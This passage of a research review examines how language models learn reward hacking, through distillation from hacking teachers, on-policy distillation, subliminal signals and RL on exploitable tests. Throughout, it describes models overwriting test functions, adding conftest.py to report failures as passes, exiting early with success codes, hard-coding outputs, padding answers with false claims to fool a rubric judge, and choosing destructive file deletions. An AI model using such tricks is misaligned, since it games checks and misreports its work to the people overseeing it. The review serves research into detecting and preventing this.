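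Real models share their parameters across prompts, so a hack learned on hard puzzles can spread to easy ones. Li and colleagues studied this in a tiny transformer with about 100,000 parameters, trained on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. Before RL, they trained the model on a target that included 3% demonstrations of these wrong answers, to mimic contaminated distillation on a small scale. They then varied how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

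When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, RL cut the share of hacks among rewarded answers from about 13% to 2.5%. When one wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, with a standard error of 5 points. At the next higher learning rate, use of this universal hack rose in all ten runs, by 60 points on average. In a control model with separate parameters for each problem, the number of problems on which the same wrong answer worked made almost no difference.

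The reason is that every problem updates the same weights. Training on a problem where the wrong answer is accepted raises that answer's probability on all problems, and training on one where it is rejected lowers it. Replacing a test with a function that returns True works on every Countdown puzzle, so no puzzle lowers the probability of this hack. This would explain why so few demonstrations were enough for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although the explanation comes from a far simpler system.

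It also suggests that some inherited hacks fade during RL. A memorised answer that passes one problem's tests is useless on the others. But a student can also learn a more general form of special-casing, copying the expected outputs from whichever tests it sees, which works on any problem with visible tests. Li and colleagues make a similar point about their theory, in which a hack's spread depends on how the model computes it, even if the resulting text differs between prompts.

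Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a more general condition. Let q be the share of hacks among all accepted responses. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of hacks, correct responses and rejected responses. Under idealised training with exact, very small steps, q grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The term on the left is positive when an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. The term on the right is never negative, but it is small when hacks are rare, so a hack that makes up 1% of accepted responses will usually start growing only if the left-hand term is positive. As q rises, the right-hand term can become the larger one, and growth in hacking can then cause further growth. This could plausibly explain why hacking starts slowly and then climbs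 steeply in Countdown-Code, but Khalifa and colleagues did not measure these gradients.

### Transfer to ordinary programming problems

To test whether the students in Countdown-Code had learned more than a trick for one puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues gave three of them HumanEval problems, with up to three visible tests per problem and the rest hidden. They then used GPT-5-nano as a judge to detect hacks. The hack rates are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests, so they are not comparable with the Countdown rates.

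Khalifa and colleagues report that hacking generally rose after both distillation and RL. The hacking rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 4% before distillation to 41% after RL, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3% to 38%. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after distillation and reached 17% only after RL. On a harder set of LeetCode problems, the rates after RL were lower, at 14% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10% for the other two models.

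The students mostly hard-coded answers on HumanEval, whereas the distilled ones had tampered with the tests in Countdown. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the students had acquired a general disposition to exploit rewards. They may have, but the results don't show that it came from the teacher. The HumanEval comparison includes neither a student trained with RL alone nor one distilled on clean traces, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had learned to hack in Countdown without a teacher. All three students might have become more willing to hard-code answers simply because RL had rewarded them for passing tests.

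The evidence for the role of the reward is better. When Khalifa and colleagues penalised hacks during RL on Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of hard-coding fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. Rewarding tampering on Countdown therefore seems to have encouraged hard-coding on the programming tasks.

Small differences between stages are less certain. The judge and human annotators agreed on 75% to 96% of the HumanEval samples they compared, depending on the model and stage. Agreement was 75% for Qwen3-8B after SFT, where the reported hack rate was 3%. Errors at that rate could hide a small rise or create a false one, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 38%.

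### Distillation on the student's own attempts

All the distillation so far used SFT on teacher-written solutions. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the student writes the response, and training moves its next-token probabilities at each point towards the teacher's. The student never has to reproduce a complete answer from the teacher, which might make it less likely to pick up the teacher's hacks.

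*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on open-ended questions about health and science. The RL reward came from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, decided whether the response met each criterion. In both methods, the teacher could see the rubric but the student could not.

The students learned to exploit the judge rather than special-case tests. When asked to derive a probability distribution, one student claimed that it had presented the derivation and that its response met the rubric criteria. The judge gave the response full marks even though it contained no derivation.

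After 600 steps of RL on science questions, a search for words and phrases of this kind flagged 75.2% of responses from the SFT-trained student and 1.7% from the OPD-trained student. A response that mentions its own merits can still answer the question, so Wang and colleagues had the flagged responses regraded with instructions to give no credit for empty claims. Regrading lowered the mean score over all responses from 0.830 to 0.404 for the SFT-trained student, but only from 0.894 to 0.889 for the OPD-trained student. Most of the credit the SFT-trained student lost had evidently come from claims the judge should not have accepted.

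Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers contained such claims among their substantive content, that SFT taught the student to copy them, and that RL reinforced them. This is plausible because they instructed the SFT teacher to maximise its total score, although they also instructed it not to mention the rubric. In another run, they dropped the instruction to maximise the score, and the student learned to write outlines instead of answers, with bullet points such as "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896, a rule for detecting such bullet points flagged 42.6% of its responses, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. The instruction therefore can't explain all the hacking, but the two percentages come from different rules, so they don't show how much it contributed.

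Wang and colleagues don't report a flagged rate for RL without distillation, so it isn't clear whether SFT taught the student the hack or OPD kept it from learning one it would otherwise have found. They also didn't remove the suspect claims from the teacher's answers and repeat the SFT, as Khalifa and colleagues did with hacks, so another effect of SFT, such as making the student's responses less varied, could equally be the cause.

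The difference between the methods may also depend on the run or the judge. On held-out science questions, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a second judge and prompted it to ignore unsupported claims. The 7-billion-parameter students scored 0.815 after SFT and RL, and 0.829 after OPD and RL. Either those SFT-trained students hacked much less than the one at step 600, or GPT-4o-mini missed much of the hacking.

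### When the teacher's signal is itself exploitable

OPD can produce a kind of reward hacking before any separate RL stage begins. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show that a common version of OPD is mathematically a form of RL, with the teacher in the role of the reward model. For a token yₜ that the student has written after the text hₜ, the update depends on

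Aₜ = log p_teacher(yₜ | hₜ) − log p_student(yₜ | hₜ)

Training favours the token more when this difference is larger. The formula measures how likely the student's next token is under the teacher, given everything the student has written so far, but not the quality of the whole response.

Cui and colleagues examined a case in which this went wrong, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, Qwen3-4B as the teacher and competition maths problems as the tasks. After OPD, 99.4% of the student's responses ran into the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and 0% of the teacher's own responses. The student's accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 5.4%. Training appeared to go smoothly because the student was getting better at producing text to which the teacher assigned high probability.

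Cui and colleagues ranked the student's responses by the teacher's signal before training began. The top tenth were already disproportionately long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. The signal probably favors such responses because text that has started repeating is easy to predict, so the teacher assigns a high probability to each further repetition even though it would rarely start repeating itself.

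This makes inheritance harder to define. Under the counterfactual definition, the student's fault still came from distillation, because a teacher with a better signal would have produced a better student. But the student did not copy the fault from the teacher's own answers, which hardly ever showed it, so searching those answers would reveal almost nothing. The two-by-two design also becomes ambiguous, because a student in the "no RL" column may already have learned from rewards on its own attempts.

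OPD may also differ from SFT in which hacks it can pass on. In two settings where OPD worked well, Cui and colleagues found that the original student, given enough attempts, could solve every problem the trained student could. OPD had only made existing solutions more frequent. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly describes the method as re-weighting what the student already explores, with results that depend on how faithful the teacher's signal is. If the same holds for hacks, OPD would amplify those the student already produces but seldom introduce new ones. SFT can introduce new ones more easily because it raises the probability of the teacher's text even if the student would never have written it. Neither study tested this with coding hacks.

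OPD is not always safer. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, OPD amplified the long, repetitive responses that the teacher scored highly. Running SFT first prevented this because the student then rarely wrote such responses. That student reached an average accuracy of 16.4% on four sets of competition problems, against 10.2% without SFT. Excluding from training any responses that hit the length limit also raised the average, to 13.2%.

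The two studies also used different versions of OPD. Wang and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the teacher's 256 most likely tokens at each point, which teaches the student about alternatives it did not choose. Cui and colleagues studied a version that scores only the token the student wrote. This difference might be one reason OPD protected students in one study and harmed them in the other, but the tasks and models also differed.

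### How far the Countdown-Code result extends

Countdown-Code provides strong causal evidence for one student on one task. It doesn't report how many times each run was repeated, and it gives no error bars. The difference between nearly 0% and 96% is too large to be ordinary noise, but hacking can take over in some runs and never start in others. If students distilled on clean traces began to hack in three runs out of ten, a single run would still look clean 70% of the time. The experiments with other models and contamination rates are some evidence that the teacher's hacks matter, but they don't show how reliably removing those hacks from the distillation data prevents hacking.

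In the toy experiment by Li and colleagues, the final share of hacks among rewarded answers ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs with the universal hack at the lower learning rate. The average of 16% was above the starting level, but the median of 11% was below it. A researcher with only one of these runs could have reported that RL suppresses hacks or that it amplifies them, depending on the run.

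*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) shows that repeated runs are possible with much larger models. It trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by GRPO on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, with four or five runs per condition. It also trained control models in a version of the environment with the loopholes patched, a comparison missing from Countdown-Code. The study varied prompts and synthetic documents about reward hacking and used no teacher solutions, so it can't show whether a student inherits hacking from its teacher, but a similar design comparing contaminated and clean teacher traces would.

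Another limit is that no student in Countdown-Code had more than 8 billion parameters. Khalifa and colleagues observe that the larger students were generally more vulnerable after distillation, but they trained these students with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while they updated all the weights of the models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The difference in hacking might therefore have come from the training method as well as from size.

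The hacks were also unusually simple. The student could see the test, edit it in a single response, and use the same edit on every puzzle. Many real coding agents work over dozens of steps, and some can't see the tests. A distilled hack that requires several coordinated steps might be harder for a student to reproduce and for RL to amplify. It might also be harder for developers to find and remove from the traces. Countdown-Code doesn't provide evidence on either point.

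Finally, the students labelled "undistilled" were all released models with their own training histories. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of hacking learned in RL, used only models from late 2024 because later models have often been trained with RL against automatic checks. Such earlier RL could mask or interact with the hacking being measured. The Qwen3 models in Countdown-Code came out in 2025, so they may have gone through such RL before the experiment.

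## Why removing visible hacks may not remove the inheritance

When Khalifa and colleagues deleted the hacks from their distillation data, the student stopped hacking, so those traces must have contributed to the hacking. If a student still hacks after such a deletion, the cause is harder to identify. It may have learned to hack in RL, but it may also have inherited the habit, because the deletion removes only the hacks that the filter detects, and the remaining traces still come from a teacher that hacks.

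An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a student hacks in 60% of its attempts after distillation on all the traces and RL on exploitable tests. When the hacks are deleted from the traces and the RL is the same, it hacks in 40%. The teacher seems to account for 20 percentage points, and RL or pretraining seems to account for the rest. Now suppose a student trained on an honest teacher's answers to the same problems, then given the same RL, would hack in only 5%. The hacking teacher then accounts for 55 points, and 35 of those came through traces that looked clean.

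### Training a hacker on honest code

In 2025, researchers used honest solutions to produce hacking in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used short coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing. For each problem, they used a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's request) to tell the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, because otherwise it would earn no reward. Under this instruction, GPT-4o-mini hacked in 28% of its attempts, according to a model judge.

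The researchers then removed the hacks. They sampled ten solutions per problem to find an honest one, filtered the results again with the judge, and checked the data by hand, which left 146 honest solutions. They also deleted the instruction to hack from the examples, then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining ordinary coding problems and honest code. The teacher was the same model, but had been given the instruction to hack.

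After fine-tuning, the student hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind, presented without the instruction. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, fine-tuning on honest solutions lowered the hack rate, as one would expect.

They also report that training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the instruction. This is less alarming than it sounds because a student that sees hacks only after an instruction to hack learns partly to follow the instruction, rather than to hack without it, as in inoculation prompting.

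The experiment covered one type of coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why commercial models hack today. Developers rarely ask a teacher model to cheat, but a teacher that has learned to hack in its own RL might also consider hacking while working on solutions that turn out honest.

In a related experiment from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model on only the non-hacking episodes from an RL run in which a model had learned to hack. They still found misalignment and some hacking, and were unsure why.

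### What the honest solutions still contained

When a filter checks only the code, the student still trains on unchecked reasoning. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes the same mismatch in ordinary distillation, where the checker extracts and runs the program but SFT trains the student on the whole response. In that study, one response passed even though its correct program was followed by unrelated text. A response that plans to special-case the tests can also pass if the model drops the plan before writing its code.

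GPT-4o-mini often reasoned about the tests even when its solutions were honest. In half of these solutions, the reasoning mentioned a test case. In 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it noted that one of the tests was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the largest of three numbers, but a test expected 10 when one of the numbers was 30. The model considered returning the first number in some cases to satisfy the test, then wrote a correct function. Most of the reasoning was less suspicious. The researchers looked at ten random solutions and considered two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

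SFT on these solutions makes the student more likely to think about satisfying the tests, even when nobody has asked it to. Once it does, it may write the special case that its teacher decided against.

Results with other models support this explanation. The researchers trained three more OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less. All three hacked more when the instruction was missing from the training examples than when it was present. The results were probably mixed because honest code lowers the hack rate while reasoning about tests raises it, so the net effect depends on the student's starting rate.

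Filters can also fail by missing hacks. When the researchers checked the GPT-4o-mini data by hand, they found two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had missed. Three hacks would be about 2% of that dataset, more than the 1.2% contamination that was enough to make some students hack in Countdown-Code. Researchers who use a judge to filter data for an ablation should therefore report how many hacks it is likely to have missed.

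### Signals without visible meaning

Even a perfect filter for hacks and suspicious reasoning might not prevent inheritance, because of what Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats. If numbers can transmit a fondness for cats, honest code might transmit a tendency to hack, and nobody could detect that tendency by reading the traces.

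In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with hacking. Their model played chess against an engine that it could beat only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board. They added a fixed vector to a teacher's internal activations, which made it attempt a hack in every game. The teacher then generated 100,000 number sequences. Students built from the same base model and trained on these sequences attempted to hack in 58.3% of games, averaged over three runs, compared with 10.9% for the base model. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher, or from teachers altered with random vectors, hacked in at most 7.3%.

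At each position, these students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, whereas ordinary SFT on recorded traces provides only the token the teacher wrote. The extra information can make a large difference. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained students on the teacher's unrelated text. A student trained with the probabilities learned part of the function, while one trained on only the written tokens learned the answer format but nothing useful about the function.

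Ordinary SFT can transmit some abilities even through text unrelated to them. A teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions, and training a student on the text of those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%.

A close relationship between teacher and student also seems important for subliminal transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between OLMo and Qwen, two separate model families, and found no transfer in either direction. In the GPT-4o-mini case, the effect also appeared in other models, which suggests that readable reasoning carried at least part of it. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so a subliminal signal may have added to it.

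The training method matters too. Nief and colleagues found that the transfer of animal preferences depended on the prompt and the size of the LoRA update, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. At one LoRA size, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, 19.9% under a different one, and 12.9% with none. The original rate was 8.9%. A student could therefore appear clean in a test after SFT and then hack more in RL only because the RL prompt is closer to the one in the distillation data.

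It is unclear how far these limits apply to hacking, because Nief and colleagues studied simple preferences and Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for their chess students. Still, subliminal learning is unlikely to explain leftover hacking in a student that learns from an unrelated teacher's written traces. It is a more plausible explanation when developers train a base model on traces from an RL-trained version of the same model.

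### When the filter changes the lesson

Deleting traces also changes which problems the student sees. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) encountered this in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, while studying a different unwanted behavior. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 short plans for harmless tasks such as compiling reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "purge", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, the student's first choice was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

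Part of this rise did not come from the teacher's habit. A student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks chose destructive actions in 16.4% of trials. The rate was 6.9% for a student whose teacher had trained on the same tasks as the deleting teacher, but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. Dang and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned teachers wrote brief plans that committed to one action immediately, and their students copied the style. In a version of the test where agents could look around before acting, both control students fell to about 5%, while the deleting teacher's student chose a destructive action first in 24.9% of trials. The 20-point gap is the better estimate of what that student inherited.

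The word filter was crude, but a stricter audit by a model removed only one of the 1,200 surviving plans. Students trained on the rest were no less destructive.

The filter itself may pass on the habit. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, depending on the run, and almost none of the control teachers'. This removed some of the 60 original prompts from the student's data entirely. Because the teacher's habit affects which prompts survive, the selection could convey the habit even if every surviving plan is harmless. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between how much data survived and how destructive the student became was not statistically significant, and larger models inherited the habit even though the filter kept most of their data. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the habit.

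Deleting coding hacks could have a similar effect. If it removes the hardest problems, the student has no example of what to do when it gets stuck. The GPT-4o-mini experiment partly avoided this by sampling ten solutions per problem, so even a problem that often led to hacks could contribute an honest solution.

The results also varied widely between runs. The three students behind the 35.5% average chose destructive actions in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials. Removing the one plan that the auditor had flagged raised the first rate from 8.8% to 27.8%, when it should have fallen if that plan had been the problem. Retraining on the same data with different random seeds may not be enough to average out this variation. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the seed used to generate the teacher's data mattered much more than the training seed, so researchers should generate fresh traces for at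 least some of the repeats.

### Controls for hidden inheritance

To test whether leftover reasoning is responsible, researchers can train the student on the teacher's code alone. If the hacking disappears, the reasoning was probably the cause. If it persists, the cause may be the code, the choice of problems or something outside the distillation data. This test would have been a useful addition to the GPT-4o-mini experiment.

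A student trained on code without reasoning may stop reasoning before it answers and solve fewer problems, which could itself encourage hacking in RL. A less drastic option is to keep the code and have an honest model rewrite the reasoning to leave out thoughts about tests. The student still learns to reason, but partly from another teacher.

Training a student from a different model family than the teacher's helps separate readable content from subliminal signals. Any capable student can learn from reasoning about tests, but subliminal signals seem to transfer only to students related to the teacher. If the second student doesn't hack, though, it may be resistant to hacking, as Llama-3.1-8B was in Countdown-Code. Researchers should therefore also train it on the unfiltered traces to check whether it can learn to hack from this teacher.

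If the second student does hack, repeated runs are again essential. When Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the filtered plans of their Llama teacher, the student's rate of destructive actions rose from 16.2% of trials to an average of 25.5%. But in one of the three runs, the rate fell to 3.6%.

The most informative control is to have a clean teacher answer the same prompts, because this removes anything the hacking teacher might have left in the data. Dubiński and colleagues did this in their letter-counting experiment. They gave the same 11,000 instructions to the original model and trained a control student on its answers with identical settings. The control student's accuracy was 26.6%, close to the untrained model's 27.3%. The other student's improvement therefore came from the teacher that had learned to count.

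Comparing students with the base model isn't a substitute for this control. In the chess experiment, students of the clean teachers hacked slightly less than the base model, so that comparison would have understated how much the cheating teacher passed on. In Dang and colleagues' single-turn test, it would have overstated what the destructive teacher passed on, since even harmless teachers made their students more destructive.

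For a coding model, the best clean teacher would be a checkpoint of the same teacher from before it began to hack. Researchers should keep only the problems that both teachers solved honestly, so that the two datasets contain the same problems. They can then run the same RL on both students. In the invented example at the start of this section, the student trained on filtered traces had a hack rate of 40% and the student trained on the clean teacher's traces had a rate of 5%, so hidden inheritance would account for 35 percentage points. If both students reached 40%, the hacking would more likely come from RL or pretraining. Developers who distil from a commercial model usually can't obtain an earlier checkpoint, so they have to use another honest model, which makes the comparison less exact.

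Experiments need to include the RL stage, because a leftover tendency too rare to notice after distillation could still grow during RL. The GPT-4o-mini, chess and file-deletion experiments all tested their students right after distillation.

### Why deletion worked in Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues did include the RL stage, so any hidden inheritance from o4-mini was too weak to matter in a run of that length.

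Nearly everything about the setup made hidden inheritance less likely. The teacher, o4-mini, cheated rarely and without being told to, so its honest traces probably contained few thoughts about tampering. The summaries of its reasoning may also have left out some of those. The exact check missed no hacks, and deleting so few traces barely changed the selection of puzzles. o4-mini and Qwen also come from different companies, so a subliminal signal is improbable.

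The two results are therefore compatible, but they don't show which of these differences was decisive. An experiment in Countdown-Code could help find out, using a hacking version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher and the original model as the student. The teacher would hack in most of its attempts, the exact check would remove every hack, and the original model is known not to hack under RL alone. If a student trained on the remaining traces began to hack in the same RL, and one trained on solutions to the same puzzles from a Qwen model that doesn't hack did not, the tendency to hack must have been passed on through traces that contained no hacks.

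## RL runs that start from models without hacking demonstrations

A student can also learn to hack without a teacher. To measure how readily this happens, researchers run RL on a released model, without teacher traces, using tests it can exploit. The result is H(0,1) in the two-by-two design. If it is high, inheritance isn't needed to explain the student's hacking. In Countdown-Code, only two of eight models learned to hack this way. Other environments have produced hacking more reliably, but some of the models trained in them had already learned from a teacher.

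### Hacking without a hint

In late 2025, researchers built an environment from medium and hard LeetCode problems in which Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, could overwrite the grader. The prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace this function by defining one with the same name. A solution counted as a hack if it passed the model's version of the tests and failed the real ones.

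Before RL, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its attempts. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 200 steps, with 256 rollouts per step and three random seeds. Hacking became dominant after 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the trained models hacked in about 79% of their attempts on new problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem but also replaced the test function. The hack rate stayed near zero when the researchers ran the same RL with the loophole closed. This control, which Countdown-Code lacked, shows that the model would not have learned to hack without being rewarded for it.

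At a rate of 0.09%, a batch of 256 rollouts has about a 21% chance of containing at least one hacking attempt. If the rate had stayed constant, the first 80 steps would have included about 18 attempts, so the delay was probably not just a wait for the first example. Early attempts may have failed, or the updates from them may have been too small to matter.

Some of the hacking may also have come from confusion about what `run_tests()` was for. In one run, the researchers explained in the prompt that the function used assertions and raised an error when a test failed. The model still learned to hack, but its hacking rate was only about 21%. One run isn't enough to tell how much the explanation mattered.

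*From Rebound to Remedy* used a very similar environment, also with 200 steps of 256 rollouts, and tested four models. The prompt never invited them to rewrite the tests. In the table, the hack rate was measured on test problems where the model could rewrite the tests, and the solve rate on the same problems without that access.

| Starting model | Loophole during RL | Hack rate | Honest solve rate |
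|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Closed | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Open | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Closed | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Open | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Open | 79.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Open | 75.2% | 14.0% |

Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B rewrote the test function in many of their rollouts from the first step. Most of these rewrites earned no reward because the models wrote real assertions that their own solutions couldn't pass. After about ten steps the models switched to solving the problems, and after about 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that could never fail. This pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

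Writing tests for one's own code is an ordinary programming habit, which the models probably learned in earlier training. RL then only had to favour tests that always passed.

How often the models could earn reward by solving problems honestly also affected their hacking. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and went back to hacking. The researchers also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models turned to successful hacking sooner.

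### The same models in other environments

Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B both resisted hacking under RL alone in Countdown-Code, where they could also rewrite the test, but they hacked in more than three quarters of their attempts on LeetCode problems. One likely reason is that the Countdown puzzles rewarded honest solutions more steadily, although the prompts and other training details also differed. A model that resists hacking in one environment is therefore a poor baseline for a student trained in another.

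*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes an environment in which Qwen3 models hardly learned to hack. The environment had about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed checker. A secure checker measured whether the program really worked. The problem descriptions contained hints that looked like specifications, logs or error messages, and a model could in principle work out the exploit from them.

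EleutherAI mainly trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. It tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, and various mixtures of exploits and training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for hacks. In one example run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. This gap overstates the hacking, because many of the programs behind it were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed checker missed. EleutherAI could not get high hack rates in any run it could feasibly study, so the effect of much longer training is unknown.

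The variety of exploits may explain why Qwen3-8B hacked so much on LeetCode and so little on EleutherAI's problems. Replacing `run_tests()` works on every LeetCode problem, while each of EleutherAI's exploits works only against the matching checker. In the toy experiment by Li and colleagues, RL reduced hacks that worked on only one problem because training on the other problems made them less likely. EleutherAI suspects instead that Qwen3 models tend not to carry a propensity to hack from one problem to another. Training Qwen3-8B on EleutherAI's problems with a single exploit that works on all of them would help decide between these explanations.

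Training on varied environments doesn't prevent hacking in every model. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two much larger models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, on a diverse set of exploitable coding environments. Both learned to hack, though neither was given any description of the hacks in prompts or added documents.

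In one environment, the testing method varied from problem to problem so that no single trick would always work, but gpt-oss-120b found one that did. It replaced the system's command-line program with a dummy that always reported success. Kimi K2.5's most common hack in that environment was to hard-code the expected outputs, so RL can teach test special-casing as well as tampering.

Yudelson and Ivanov helped the models find hacks by arranging the environments in a curriculum that encouraged exploration and changing the mix as the models mastered some of them. They describe the hacking as reliable but don't give an overall rate, the length of training or the number of seeds. Kimi K2.5 was less inclined to hack at the start and learned less hacking, and it never found the hacks in one set of software-repair tasks.

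Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on a subset of the same environments and tested it on ImpossibleBench tasks, which a model can't pass honestly. Averaged over repeated runs, its hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on the LiveCodeBench tasks and only slightly on the SWE-bench tasks. The model wasn't trained on these tasks, so the figures measure how far the hacking spread to new problems and may understate how much it hacked during RL.

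### Supplying the knowledge but not the demonstrations

Some models rarely find, by chance, a hack that RL could reinforce. Yudelson and Ivanov mention that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting its Claude models to find hacks unaided. In the study from the previous section, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) therefore told their models about the hacks before or during RL. They either described the hacks in the system prompt or first trained the model on synthetic documents that discussed them, such as invented news articles and blog posts. The model learned that the hacks existed without imitating recorded solutions that used them.

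The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, repeated both versions with public models and published its code. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and both sizes of gpt-oss. The models solved hard programming-contest problems whose tests they could defeat in three ways:

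- They could end the program with a success code before any test ran.
- They could return an object that claims to equal everything.
- They could add a file named `conftest.py`, which the testing tool loads automatically, and use it to report failures as passes.

In the prompted version, the researchers described the hacks and asked the models not to use them. All four models still learned to hack under most of the KL penalty settings tried. In a separate comparison of six prompts, Olmo 7B learned to hack with every prompt. It learned earliest when it was asked to hack and latest when it was forbidden to.

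In the document version, the models trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents, went through a short stage of instruction tuning, and then started RL with a prompt that didn't mention hacking. Both Olmo models learned to hack with each of two random seeds, but neither gpt-oss model did. Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration to get this much hacking, partly by sampling more rollouts per problem. When they accidentally combined the documents with the prompt that mentioned hacking, all four models learned to hack.

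The failure of gpt-oss to learn to hack is surprising, because the same models did so in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments without documents or prompts. Those environments offered many more ways to cheat, and the curriculum may have led the models to the easier ones first.

Golechha and colleagues' controls closed the loophole but kept the documents, so they don't show whether Olmo needed the documents to learn the hacks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It is mostly about how hacks spread between cooperating models, but Hu and colleagues first trained single models on hard contest problems with the same three loopholes. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 14B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B with 500 steps of GRPO.

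When the system prompt described the hacks, hacks came to make up almost all passing solutions in all four models, even when the prompt prohibited them. In the document version, the models were trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents based on facts that presented the hacks as misaligned behaviour. All four learned to hack in RL, although Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so later and less often.

Hu and colleagues also tried RL without the documents, and the documents without RL, on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B. In both cases the models rarely passed even the exploitable tests, so they can't have hacked successfully very often. This resembles the interaction in Countdown-Code, with documents in place of a teacher's hacks. But the evidence is less direct, because Hu and colleagues used these controls to see whether other models would copy the controls' code, and they don't report the controls'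 hack rates.

These controls also limit what one can conclude from the LeetCode experiments. Honest reward was scarce on the hard contest problems too, yet RL alone didn't lead to frequent hacking. Scarce honest reward probably encourages hacking only if the model already hacks successfully some of the time.

Hu and colleagues' hack counts miss test special-casing. They include only the three hacks listed above, and the strict checker uses the same test inputs as the exploitable one, so a program with hard-coded answers passes both. In the document version, most of the Qwen models' apparently honest passes were hard-coded. The true hack rate was higher than the reported one, and the study can't show how much of the special-casing depended on the documents.

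### Knowing a hack and being disposed to use it

Golechha and colleagues measured knowledge and behaviour separately. Models trained on the documents mentioned the specific hacks in 25–30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But on exploitable problems, before RL and without hints, the document-trained models hacked very rarely and the original models never did. The documents had taught the models about the hacks but made them only slightly more likely to use them. In the Olmo models, RL then turned this slight tendency into regular hacking.

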